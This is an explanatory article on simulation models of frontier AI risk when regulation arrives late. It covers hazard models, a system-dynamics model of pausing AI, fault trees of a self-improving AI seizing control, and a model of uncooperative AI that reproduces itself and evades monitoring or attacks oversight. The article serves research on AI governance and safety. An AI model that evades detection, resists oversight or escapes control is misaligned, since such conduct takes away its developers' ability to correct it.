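# Simulation models of frontier AI risk when policy comes late

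## What does it mean to simulate a policy delay?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which a handful of companies train using very large amounts of computing power. During 2026, governments and some of those companies debated whether and when to slow the development of these models. Part of that debate rests on simulation models, which are sets of equations or rules that a researcher runs forward in time. The researcher runs the model once with a policy taking effect early and once with the same policy taking effect late, then compares the results. Nobody can make this comparison by observation, because only one of the two histories happens.

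### Two meanings of "delay"

Action delay, which people usually regret, is the time from when a danger becomes visible, or someone proposes a policy, until the policy takes effect. Development delay is how long a policy postpones a given level of AI capability, usually on purpose.

The Covid-19 pandemic gives an example of both action delay and development delay. The United Kingdom went into mandatory lockdown on 23 March 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, concludes that the lockdown should have come one week earlier, and cites modelling under which England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave. Garden Court North Chambers, in *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, put the difference at 48 percent of first-wave deaths, so by that estimate one week of action delay nearly doubled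 the number of deaths. A year later, when the Delta variant emerged, the four governments of the UK postponed planned relaxations of the rules so that vaccination could progress. This corresponds to development delay, because the governments held back a step that would raise exposure until more protection was in place.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, illustrated action delay in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, while AI advances rapidly. Five months later, Anthropic provided an example of development delay when it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*,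 2026). Deliberate slowing of this kind is called "pacing". *Should we pace AI self-improvement* (Noahpinion, 2026) describes it as a way to allow time for precautions such as better biosecurity and better alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

News reports use "delay" both for policy that comes late and for AI development that is postponed. The BBC, in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* (2025), wrote of a "week-long delay" that cost lives, while the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, refers to a "training delay" that Anthropic undertook for safety. The claim that "a twelve-month delay raises the risk" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the reader knows which kind is meant. The two are also measured differently. Action delay is counted in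 months on the policy calendar. For development delay, the economist Li Gan measures how much later each level of capability arrives than it would at full speed, and uses the largest gap. A disclosure law that takes a year to pass and postpones no model has twelve months of action delay and zero development delay. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the regulator promises a *maximum* development delay, because a rival might otherwise overtake the leading country. That promise limits how much regulation can slow AI development, and is not a call for quicker legislation.

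### Stocks, flows, loops and lags

System dynamics simulates a system as stocks, flows, feedback loops and time lags. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. In an epidemic, the number of infected people is a stock, with new infections flowing in and recoveries flowing out. At each short time step, the computer adds the inflow to the stock and subtracts the outflow. Models of AI often include stocks of installed computing power and safety knowledge, meaning what researchers have learned about keeping AI systems under control.

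A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. In an epidemic, for example, infected people infect others, who go on to infect more. The AI counterpart is using AI to develop AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The figure is self-reported, and code shipped is a loose proxy for research progress, but it shows that the loop would operate through engineering work.

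A balancing loop counteracts a change. In an epidemic, for example, rising case numbers lead a government to restrict contact, which reduces infections. Similarly, harm from AI might raise public concern, concern might lead to regulation, and regulation might slow development. A lag is the time between a change in one quantity and its effect on another. Action delay is a lag in the balancing loop, during which the reinforcing loop continues unopposed.

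How much a delay matters depends on how fast the rest of the system changes. Systems analyst Donella Meadows's list of twelve places to intervene in a system includes "the lengths of delays, relative to the rate of system change." A one-week delay nearly doubled first-wave Covid deaths in England, but would hardly matter in pension reform.

If some measure of AI capability doubles every four months and a rule takes effect 12 months late, the measure will have doubled three times, reaching 8 times its value when the rule was due. If the measure is the length of task that systems can complete, a rule written for systems that can complete two-hour tasks would take effect when systems can complete sixteen-hour tasks. In general, the factor is 2^(D/d), where D is the action delay and d is the doubling time. For a 12-month delay, the factor is 4 if the doubling time is six months and 16 if it is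 three months, so a modest error in the doubling time changes the result a great deal.

The formula also shows two ways to reduce 8 to 4. Legislators can cut the action delay from 12 months to 8, or developers can slow down so that doubling takes six months. Meadows leaned towards slowing the system because many delays are hard to shorten; *Leverage Points*, a university web page on her essay, quotes her remark that "There is more leverage in slowing the system down". This is the basic argument for development delay as an answer to action delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) applies it to AI, arguing for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

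### From capability to danger

Eight times the capability, on whatever scale, need not mean eight times the danger. Modellers relate the two using the hazard rate, a concept borrowed from the study of environmental catastrophes. It is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

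Hazard rates add up over time, and the sum is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

With a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. H and P are almost equal at low values, but the gap widens as H grows. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent, and one of 3 gives 95 percent. A hazard rate can also exceed 1. It reaches 1.20 a month at the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, and one month at that rate implies about a 70 percent probability of catastrophe.

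The danger has two parts. State hazard comes from keeping a model of a given capability in operation, so it mounts with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with properties that are still unknown, so it mounts with each gain in capability, however long that gain takes. Gan writes the hazard rate at time t as

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where F is capability, h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of capability, dF/dt is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales both dangers down.

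Whether slower development reduces risk depends on what people learn in the extra time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month, the whole climb to some higher capability carries a step hazard of 0.12, and safety knowledge is left out at first. If the climb takes 12 months, H = 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24, a probability of 21 percent. If it takes 24 months, H rises to 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, or 30 percent, because the delay adds months of exposure and removes none of the steps. If researchers use the extra year well enough to halve both hazards throughout, H drops to 0.18 and the probability to 16 percent.

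The same arithmetic shows why a year of development delay does not undo a year of action delay. In this example, state hazard starts at 1 percent a month and doubles every four months along with capability (a pure assumption). The example ignores step hazard and safety research. Over 12 months without a pause, the hazard adds up to about 0.40, which gives a 33 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 11 percent if a pause had begun on the first day. By the end of that year, the hazard is 8 percent a month. A year-long pause that begins then holds the hazard at that level and adds 12 × 0.08 = 0.96. A world that came through the first year unharmed would still face a 62 percent chance of catastrophe during the pause.

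### Scenarios and forecasts

All of these percentages come from conditional scenarios, which work out what follows from stated assumptions. They are not forecasts, which assign probabilities to events and can later be checked against what happened. A conditional scenario can be free of error even if its assumptions never come true.

Gan's scenario has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and policy proposals for advanced AI. Gan sets the size of the hazard so that the full-speed run reproduces it. Choosing a model's parameters to match chosen data or judgments is called calibration. The 75 percent is therefore an input, and reporting that "the model finds a 75 percent risk" mistakes it for a result. A companion paper on pause agreements, Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*,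 gives the same warning: "The numbers describe a scenario; they are not estimates". Other people would choose a different input. Gan mentions a forecasting group that puts the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

The Covid-19 inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths is also conditional, because the earlier lockdown never took place. But epidemiologists could fit their models to the infections and deaths that did occur. No such record exists for a loss of control over AI. A scenario can still show how much the result changes when one assumption changes and the rest stay fixed. In the pause-agreement paper, two rival countries can sustain voluntary cooperation for 18.9 months, but that figure is far less informative than how much it changes with the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the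 figure rises to 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never sustainable.

### Types of model

An early model of catastrophe from advanced AI had no clock in it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built ASI-PATH, a diagram of how an AI that repeatedly improves itself might come to seize control from humanity. Its core is a fault tree, a tool that engineers use for nuclear power plants. The catastrophe sits at the top, and below it branch the events and conditions that could bring it about, joined by logic gates. Under an AND gate every condition has to hold; under an OR gate one is enough. ASI-PATH requires six conditions together:

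- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- someone builds an AI able to start the process
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals

The two authors attached an influence diagram to the tree, with arrows running from possible interventions, such as boards that review risky research, to the events each might affect. They assigned no probabilities because they thought the values were too uncertain to set without much more research. They also could not settle the logic at two gates, which they marked "AND/OR?". This was an early acknowledgment of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which relations belong in a model and what form they take.

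The tree represents time only by distinguishing safety failures before the AI's takeoff from failures during it, and fast takeoffs from slow ones. Barrett and Baum discuss a timing trade-off in their text: an AI built earlier might take off more slowly and be easier to contain, but there would be less opportunity to design it safely. The diagram doesn't include that trade-off. It also doesn't distinguish a review board that starts work a year late from one that starts on time, unless an analyst first assigns probabilities and then revises them by hand. Later types of model include time in their equations, except for role-play, in which people act as governments and companies and the organisers set the timeline.

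| Type of model | What it represents | What it can show about timing | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree (Barrett and Baum) | Combinations of events that lead to one outcome | Whether a safeguard has to work before or during some event | How long anything takes, or what a month costs |
| System dynamics | Stocks, flows, loops and lags | How a lag in regulation changes growth and overshoot | Whether the loops in the diagram exist in the world |
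| Takeoff model | Capability growth as AI does more of the research | How far capability moves during a lag | How dangerous each level of capability is |
| Hazard model | Danger per month and per step | How risk changes with the start and length of a pause | The true size of the hazard, which the modeller supplies |
| Game between rivals | Choices of parties that respond to each other | Whether there is time to answer a rival's secret advance | What real governments value, since the payoffs are assumptions |
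| Role-play exercise | Decisions by people under time pressure | Where decisions stall | Probabilities, or a result that a second group would repeat |

Modellers often stack these types. Gan's pause-agreement paper builds a game on a hazard model, which is built on a takeoff model. The takeoff period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed it lasts 18 months, but capability reaches the halfway mark only after about 15. Little of the capability growth therefore happens during a three-month delay near the start of the period, but about half of it happens if a rule due in month 15 is three months late.

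By late 2026 these were practical questions. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to limit the speed of AI self-improvement, with waiting periods before a new model may help build its successors. Legislators who take up such a proposal will need time to pass it, and the models will keep improving in the meantime.

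## What do system-dynamics models of AI governance show about acting late?

In late 2025 the organisers of the AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which teams spend three months on a research project, invited applicants to help build a system-dynamics model of the routes to an international treaty pausing AI. The project's stated aim was to inform the strategy of PauseAI, a campaign group, and its allies, without assuming that a treaty is the best option. Will Petillo, lwen2027 (a forum username) and colleagues published the result in June 2026 as *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*. Users can run the model in Insight Maker, a simulation tool, and set its sliders to match their own beliefs.

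### Layers, loops and scales

The model has three layers. Reality covers the technical and market forces that drive AI development. Perception covers present harms and the prospect of future ones. Response covers how public concern, activism and industry influence shape domestic and international regulation. Response feeds back into Reality because regulation limits growth.

Petillo and colleagues describe four core loops. In the first, a reinforcing loop, AI helps to develop AI, and each advance brings better tools and more investment. The second runs through safety research, which gains better tools and more advanced models to study as AI improves, but has to keep up with the growing power of the systems it is meant to control. The third is a balancing loop in which harm, including loss of human control and costs to society, leads to public grievance and then to regulation. The fourth is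 a contest over how readily harm leads to regulation, in which activists speed up the process and vested interests obstruct it.

The team also traces a loop that works against regulation. Rapid growth makes the economy depend on AI, that dependence funds lobbying against a pause, and the lobbying lets growth continue. If this loop is as strong as the team believes, delay in acting is partly self-perpetuating, because each month without a rule gives opponents of regulation more resources.

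All quantities run on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and the team warns that many of the model's assumptions break down at that point. The scale keeps the mathematics simple, but it forces the team to treat everything as a continuous quantity, so scandals and accidents enter the model as an "incident rate", a kind of average. If major incidents came at random, twice a year on average, the model would show a steady flow of grievance, but in reality there would be a 37 percent chance of six months passing without an incident. Legislators who act only after a headline would wait through those months, and the model omits that delay.

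### From an incident to a rule

Several steps separate an incident from a regulation. The public has to learn of the incident and take offence, the offence has to become political pressure, politicians have to respond, and their response has to become a rule. Petillo and colleagues argue that each step weakens the signal and adds delay, although their post gives no measured delay for any step. As an invented example, if each of five steps takes two months and passes on 70 percent of the signal it receives, about 17 percent of the original signal arrives after ten months.

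The team draws two recommendations from this. The first is to shorten the path. A transparency law such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill, could be important, even though it may look mild, if it lets a government respond much sooner to later incidents. The second, which the team considers more important, is to add gain, meaning a step that passes on a stronger signal than it receives. A public that reacts to what an incident implies about the future, not only to the damage done, would supply gain, as would politicians who go further than voters demand. In the invented example, making one step double the signal raises the final strength from 17 percent to 48 percent. Halving the time one step takes saves a month but leaves the strength at 17 percent.

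These recommendations come from following arrows on a diagram. The team did not compute them by comparing simulation runs, and it reports no estimate of what a given delay costs. It says openly that drawing the causal structure is the point of the exercise and that the simulated output "mainly serves as a consistency check": when a run produces something implausible, the team goes back and looks for the faulty logic. That is a reasonable way to find mistakes. But a model corrected until its results look plausible cannot then serve as independent evidence that those results are right. Nor did the team carry out a sensitivity analysis, in which a modeller varies the parameters over reasonable ranges to see which conclusions survive. It names this as the natural next step and blames a lack of time and suitable tools. Until someone does it, the team's claim that the speed of incident response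 is among the strongest levers in the model remains a hypothesis. (The team also answers the familiar objection that putting numbers on vague ideas makes them look settled. In its experience, precision exposed assumptions that nobody had examined.)

### Capacity and its limiter

One part of the work does give a definite result about late action. It is a mini-model with two quantities, a capacity that reinforces its own growth and a limiter meant to contain it. Petillo and colleagues describe its behaviour in words. The shape of the capacity curve depends on the rate at which the gap between capacity and limiter turns into more limiter, divided by the rate at which capacity accelerates. If this ratio is below 1, capacity grows exponentially. At exactly 1 it grows linearly, and above 1 it eventually levels off. Everything else changes only the scale of the graph.

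The post states no equations, but a simple pair reproduces this description. Let C be capacity, L the limiter, and g = C − L the gap between them, the part of capacity that no limit yet covers. Suppose the gap drives both:

dC/dt = a·g

dL/dt = k·g

Here a is the acceleration rate of capacity, and k is the rate at which the gap turns into regulation. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dg/dt = (a − k)·g, so the gap after time t is

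g(t) = g₀·e^((a−k)t),

where g₀ is the gap at the start. If k is smaller than a, the gap widens exponentially and capacity grows with it. Regulation still slows the growth: with a = 1 and k = 0.5 a year, the gap doubles every 16.6 months instead of every 8.3. If k equals a, the gap stays constant and capacity rises by the same amount each year. If k is larger than a, the gap closes and capacity stops growing after a total rise of

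a·g₀/(k − a).

With a = 1 per year, k = 1.5 per year and g₀ = 1, capacity rises by 2 in total. Doubling both a and k gives the same total in half the time, which agrees with the team's statement that only their ratio changes the shape. Other equations could produce the same three shapes, so the exact figures apply only to this reconstruction, not to the team's own model.

### A late start

Petillo and colleagues do not report a run in which the limiter starts late. The reconstruction can easily include one as an extension of their model. Let regulation do nothing (k = 0) for an action delay τ, and then begin at its normal strength. During the delay the gap grows to g₀·e^(aτ), and capacity rises by g₀·(e^(aτ) − 1). After that the earlier formula applies, with the larger gap in place of g₀. Adding the two parts gives a total rise of

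g₀·[e^(aτ)·k/(k − a) − 1].

With the same values as before, a one-year delay raises the total from 2 to 7.15. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the delay and the strength of regulation.

| Action delay | Weak regulation (k = 1.1) | Medium (k = 1.5) | Strong (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 17.1 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 28.9 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
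| 2 years | 80.3 | 21.2 | 10.1 |

*Total rise in capacity before it levels off, with a = 1 a year and g₀ = 1.*

Growth stops in every cell. Whether it stops depends on the sign of k − a, which does not involve the delay. The delay only determines how large the gap is when regulation begins. Since everything in the model is proportional to the gap, a gap 2.7 times larger makes the subsequent rise 2.7 times larger too. The factor e^(aτ) is the continuous-growth form of the earlier factor 2^(D/d).

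The speed of the whole system affects the plateau's height only when regulation is late. Doubling both a and k with no delay makes the plateau arrive sooner but doesn't change its height. With a one-year delay, the same doubling raises the plateau from 7.15 to 21.2, the same increase as adding a second year of delay.

Stricter rules are a poor substitute for earlier ones. To keep the total rise at 2 after a one-year delay, k would have to be about 10.6 instead of 1.5, seven times as strong. Once the delay reaches 13 months, no value of k is enough, because capacity has already risen by 2 before regulation begins. This qualifies the camp team's ranking of gain above speed. In the mini-model, loss along the path from incident to rule lowers k, and lag raises τ. Gain comes first in that growth never levels off unless k is above a, but a higher k cannot undo growth that happened before regulation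 began.

Growth in the mini-model stops even when regulation comes late, but that may not be reassuring, because the model has no level of capacity that counts as too high and the real world may have one. Suppose people lose control of AI once capacity has risen by 4. With medium regulation, growth levels off before that point only if the delay is six months or less. The full AI Safety Camp model has a boundary of this sort at 1 on its capability scale, where many of its assumptions fail.

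The other feature is that regulation can expand without limit. The larger the gap, the faster the limiter rises, as if a government facing eight times the problem could write and enforce rules eight times as fast. If the limiter can rise by at most 2 units a year, the conclusion changes. Capacity grows at a·g, so with a = 1 it outgrows the fastest possible regulation once the gap exceeds 2, and the gap then widens forever. Starting from g₀ = 1, the gap reaches 2 after 8.3 months. The same regulation stops growth if it starts before then, but never does if it starts later. The camp team's diagrams point to further reasons why acting late might be decisive, none of which the mini-model includes: developers can hardly take back a model whose weights they have released openly, AI systems that copy themselves without human help may be a point of no return, and training across many scattered sites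 could weaken controls on computing power, which the team sees as a near-term lever.

### A model of oversight with no policymaker in it

The AI research group EleutherAI (2026), in *Dynamical models of AI governability*, models a different balancing loop, in which developers and well-behaved AI systems find and correct misbehaviour in the AI that builds more AI. The group asks whether this correction keeps pace as AI takes over more of the work.

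The central quantity is q, the uncooperative share of AI labour. AI labour is the work that AI systems put into making the next systems. It counts as uncooperative if thorough later audits would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to produce successors that behave the same way. The share starts at 5 percent and moves according to

q′ = γ·(F_u/F − q).

F is all the new AI labour produced, F_u is the uncooperative part of it, and γ is the speed at which new systems replace old ones. If 8 percent of new labour is uncooperative and the current share is 5 percent, the share rises towards 8. The uncooperative part has two sources:

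F_u = (1 − O)·(ℓ + r·q).

Leakage, ℓ, is the uncooperative behaviour that people and cooperative AI produce by accident, for example through training that generalises badly. The term r·q represents uncooperative AI reproducing itself, and r = 1 means it does so as effectively as cooperative AI. O is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have learned to detect and fix, and it reduces both sources equally. An output filter discards the work it catches, while retraining can turn that work into useful cooperative work. In EleutherAI's central setting, 70 percent of the work developers catch is lost.

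O depends in turn on three stocks: b, misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed; s, misbehaviour they have fixed; and e, the ways misbehaviour escapes notice.

b′ = M − ρ·b − b

s′ = ρ·b − s

e′ = E − e

O = s/(b + s + e)

M is new monitoring, which people and cooperative AI produce. E is new opacity, which arises partly because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch and partly because uncooperative AI tries to evade detection. Known problems move from b to s at the repair rate ρ.

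The primes in these equations mean change per unit of growth in AI labour rather than per month, where one unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7. The last term in each line is there because, in this model, a stock of fixes covers a shrinking share of what AI does if nobody adds to it while AI labour grows.

A simplified version of the model shows why the outcome is so sensitive. Suppose humans no longer contribute, r = 1, filters discard no work, 6 percent of cooperative effort leaks, and O, the fraction of misbehaviour that developers fix, is constant. The uncooperative share q then settles where q = (1 − O)·[0.06·(1 − q) + q]. If developers fix half of all misbehaviour, q settles at about 6 percent. If they fix 20 percent, it settles at 19 percent, and if they fix 10 percent, at 35 percent. If they fix none, uncooperative AI takes over completely, however small the leak, because no uncooperative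 effort becomes cooperative again. In the full model, O falls as uncooperative AI grows, because evasion increases and monitoring decreases, and this lets uncooperative AI grow further.

With EleutherAI's central parameters, the share in the full model settles at about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent line that the group uses, somewhat arbitrarily, to mark high risk. Halving the leakage, tripling the monitoring effort or raising the repair rate about sixfold would each bring the share below 10 percent. When parameters are drawn from plausible ranges, 35 percent of runs end below the line. All of these changes matter less than an assumption behind the leakage estimate, which is that all the misbehaviour audits find today is self-propagating. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is not yet true. If a tenth of it were, the share would settle at about 1.5 percent. The 25 percent figure is therefore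 best read as the outcome if misbehaviour becomes heritable in the way the group expects.

### What EleutherAI's model implies about lateness

EleutherAI's model holds policy fixed throughout each run, so it does not represent a law that arrives late. It does include a related lag between documenting a problem and fixing it. The central repair rate is 1.27 per unit of growth, which implies an average wait of 0.79 units, or just under six months at the group's central estimate of 2.4 doublings of AI labour a year. The sixfold faster repair that would rescue the central path means fixing known problems in about one month. Even instant repair would leave the share at about 8 percent, because developers cannot fix problems they have not found.

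A lower initial share of uncooperative AI, or more careful human developers, changes the early course of the central path, but the share then converges on the same long-run level. This suggests that a late improvement in monitoring would eventually bring the share to the same plateau as an early one, after a longer period at a higher level. EleutherAI did not test this, and it would be unwise to rely on it, because the group considers the model valid only while cooperative AI greatly outnumbers uncooperative AI. Outside that range, uncooperative systems might attack oversight instead of avoiding it, and the people and systems doing the correcting might run out of capacity, like the regulator with a ceiling in the capacity-limiter example.

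In the simulations, waiting gives a government better evidence, but many of the bad worlds are already far along when it arrives. EleutherAI uses parity, the point at which AI contributes as much as people to AI development, as a reference date, and its central path reaches parity after about a year. If observed misbehaviour at parity is no higher than today, 60 percent of the simulated worlds end well; if it is higher, 29 percent do. When AI labour has grown to five times the human contribution, the same test gives 79 percent and 22 percent. At the central growth rate, that point comes about a year after parity. But among runs that end above 20 percent uncooperative, the fastest quarter pass 20 percent within about five months of parity, so a government that waited for the better test would get it after the worlds most in need of action had crossed that line. Even then, a good result would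 not prove safety, because every good path in the sample has a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely.

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a faster or slower takeoff changes when events happen but not how they unfold. A development delay that slowed monitoring and repair as much as everything else would only postpone the same outcome. A delay changes the outcome only if safety work continues at close to its old monthly pace while AI growth slows, so that developers find and fix more problems each time AI labour doubles.

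## How much time would a waiting period, a pause or a compute limit buy?

A pause or waiting period is usually shorter or longer than the delay it causes in AI development. In the simulations below, a six-week halt to one stage of training postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, while a two-month wait before using new models for research postpones superintelligence by four months. Researchers usually estimate the delay with takeoff models.

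### The proposal of 30 November 2026

In the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He wants to prevent the extreme form, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

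Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period without a law requiring it, and The Straits Times reported that the company may lengthen it over time. The restriction applies to research inside the company. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to the Tech Trenches newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Delaying a finished model's public release is a different policy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count it as pacing, because the company's capabilities keep growing at the same speed.

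### How a takeoff model turns a rule into a delay

Most of the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. It combines a projection of the leading company's computing power with the efficiency of the company's algorithms to get "effective compute". An algorithm that achieves the same result with half the chips doubles effective compute. More effective compute means more capable AI, which writes code faster and has better "research taste", or judgment about which experiments are worth running. Algorithms then improve faster, which raises effective compute again.

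The model outputs dates for several milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, the Automated Coder, as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) passes a similar test for all of AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which marks the end of the takeoff period, can automate nearly all white-collar work.

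The forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They originally based this on METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. In August 2026 they added two other measures, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They prefer uplift. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, and extend the trend until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project puts that level at 20 in its simple extrapolation and 32 in the median case of the full model. If AI made engineers twice as fast today and the doubling time were four months (both numbers are invented), uplift would reach 20 in 17 months and 32 in about 20 months.

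A modeller estimates the effect of a waiting period by running the simulation twice, once without restrictions and once with research limited to the best model that has completed its wait. The effect is how much later each milestone arrives in the second run. Because the parameters are uncertain, the modeller repeats the comparison with many sets of values and reports the median delay.

The forecast starting date has recently moved earlier. In response to METR's November findings on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given SAR only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

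### What 60 days would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applied this model to Amodei's proposal two days after he published it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) had reported the AI Futures Project's own runs the day before.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
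|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The two analyses agree closely, but they use the same model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. They attribute this to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

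Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. He calls this generous because the proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might pass small improvements to its researchers one at a time, each below the threshold. A forum post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to prevent this. Developers would start the waiting period by filing a fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor. Each new model would be compared with the last one that had completed its wait, so small improvements could not add up unnoticed.

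Enforcement is also difficult. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company observes the 14 days, and that Anthropic itself decides which work is capability research and which is exempt safety research. The simulations assume perfect compliance. If exempt safety research also produced methods that made models more capable, the real delay would be shorter.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement, which postpones superintelligence until 2040. A four-month delay is very small by comparison, but it looks better as a first rule that a regulator could later extend, which Amodei's text allows.

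The date from which any delay counts is also quite uncertain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures model that splits research taste into two skills, choosing ideas that still work in large training runs and judging whether success on a measurable test means real progress. The second skill is hard to check and therefore hard to train an AI to do. If it improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year instead of 3, at the 2025 pace of progress, the model's date for TED-AI moves from June 2027 to February 2029. Changing this one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, about five times the delay from the 60-day wait.

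### Why a 21-month lag buys only 12 months

In Gan's scenario, which also covers the takeoff period, delaying development by 12 months requires limiting research to models that are 21 months old. That is a little over half a day of delay for each day of lag, compared with about two days for each day of waiting in Gould and Bostock's simulation. Most of this gap comes from comparing a short lag with a long one, so the two simulations differ less than these rates suggest.

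Gan's equation for the growth of capability F under a lag of ℓ months is, in simplified form,

dF/dt = θ · 10^F(t−ℓ) · √(research compute).

F runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, and θ is a constant that makes the full-speed period last 18 months. The middle term represents the loop, in which AI makes research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, with the same compute. Compute doubles every six months whatever happens.

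If older models lie on the same growth path, this equation gives a delay of 2.6 months for a two-month lag, 7.6 months for a nine-month lag (the AI Futures Project's own example of such a rule), and 12 months for a 21-month lag. Each extra month of lag therefore adds less delay than the one before. Gould and Bostock's results show the same pattern on a smaller scale, since their 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as their 14-day wait but produces only 3.4 times the delay.

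A short lag can delay progress by more than its own length because the loop speeds up. A two-month-old model does research at 95 percent of the newest model's speed at the start of Gan's period, but at only 40 percent by the end of the full-speed run. The delay from a long lag is limited because the lag can take away the help of better AI but not the growing compute. Even if research AI never improved beyond the Automated Coder, Gan's lab would reach TED-AI after 30 months, only 12 months late.

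The same 60 days produce a delay of 2.6 months in Gan's model and a little over four months in Gould and Bostock's. A stronger loop could explain the difference. If AI made research a hundred times as fast by the end of the period, instead of ten times, and the full-speed run still lasted 18 months, Gan's equation would give a delay of 4.2 months for a two-month lag. The AI Futures model has a different structure, so this doesn't prove that its loop is that strong, but a difference of this size in the loop would be enough to explain the longer delay.

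The starting point matters too. Gan counts from the Automated Coder, while Lifland's wait starts in January 2027, before that milestone in most of the project's forecasts. Lifland's runs already show about two months of delay by the time SAR arrives. Subtracting medians, a crude method, leaves roughly 1.5 to 3 months of delay between SAR and TED-AI, close to Gan's figure for the whole takeoff period.

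### Limits on compute

Since growing compute weakens a long lag, a regulator might restrict compute directly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C the compute used to train a model, A the efficiency of algorithms, and E the compute used for experiments. F is an unspecified function, not Gan's capability index. The second equation describes how experiments produce better algorithms, and a β above zero means that ideas become harder to find. After a while, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. The time horizon and total research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with the equations, this implies that the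 growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stayed the same and compute varied about ten-thousandfold. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within groups, and 95 percent after they adjusted for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The fit levelled off slightly at the top, and the authors do not consider the evidence decisive.

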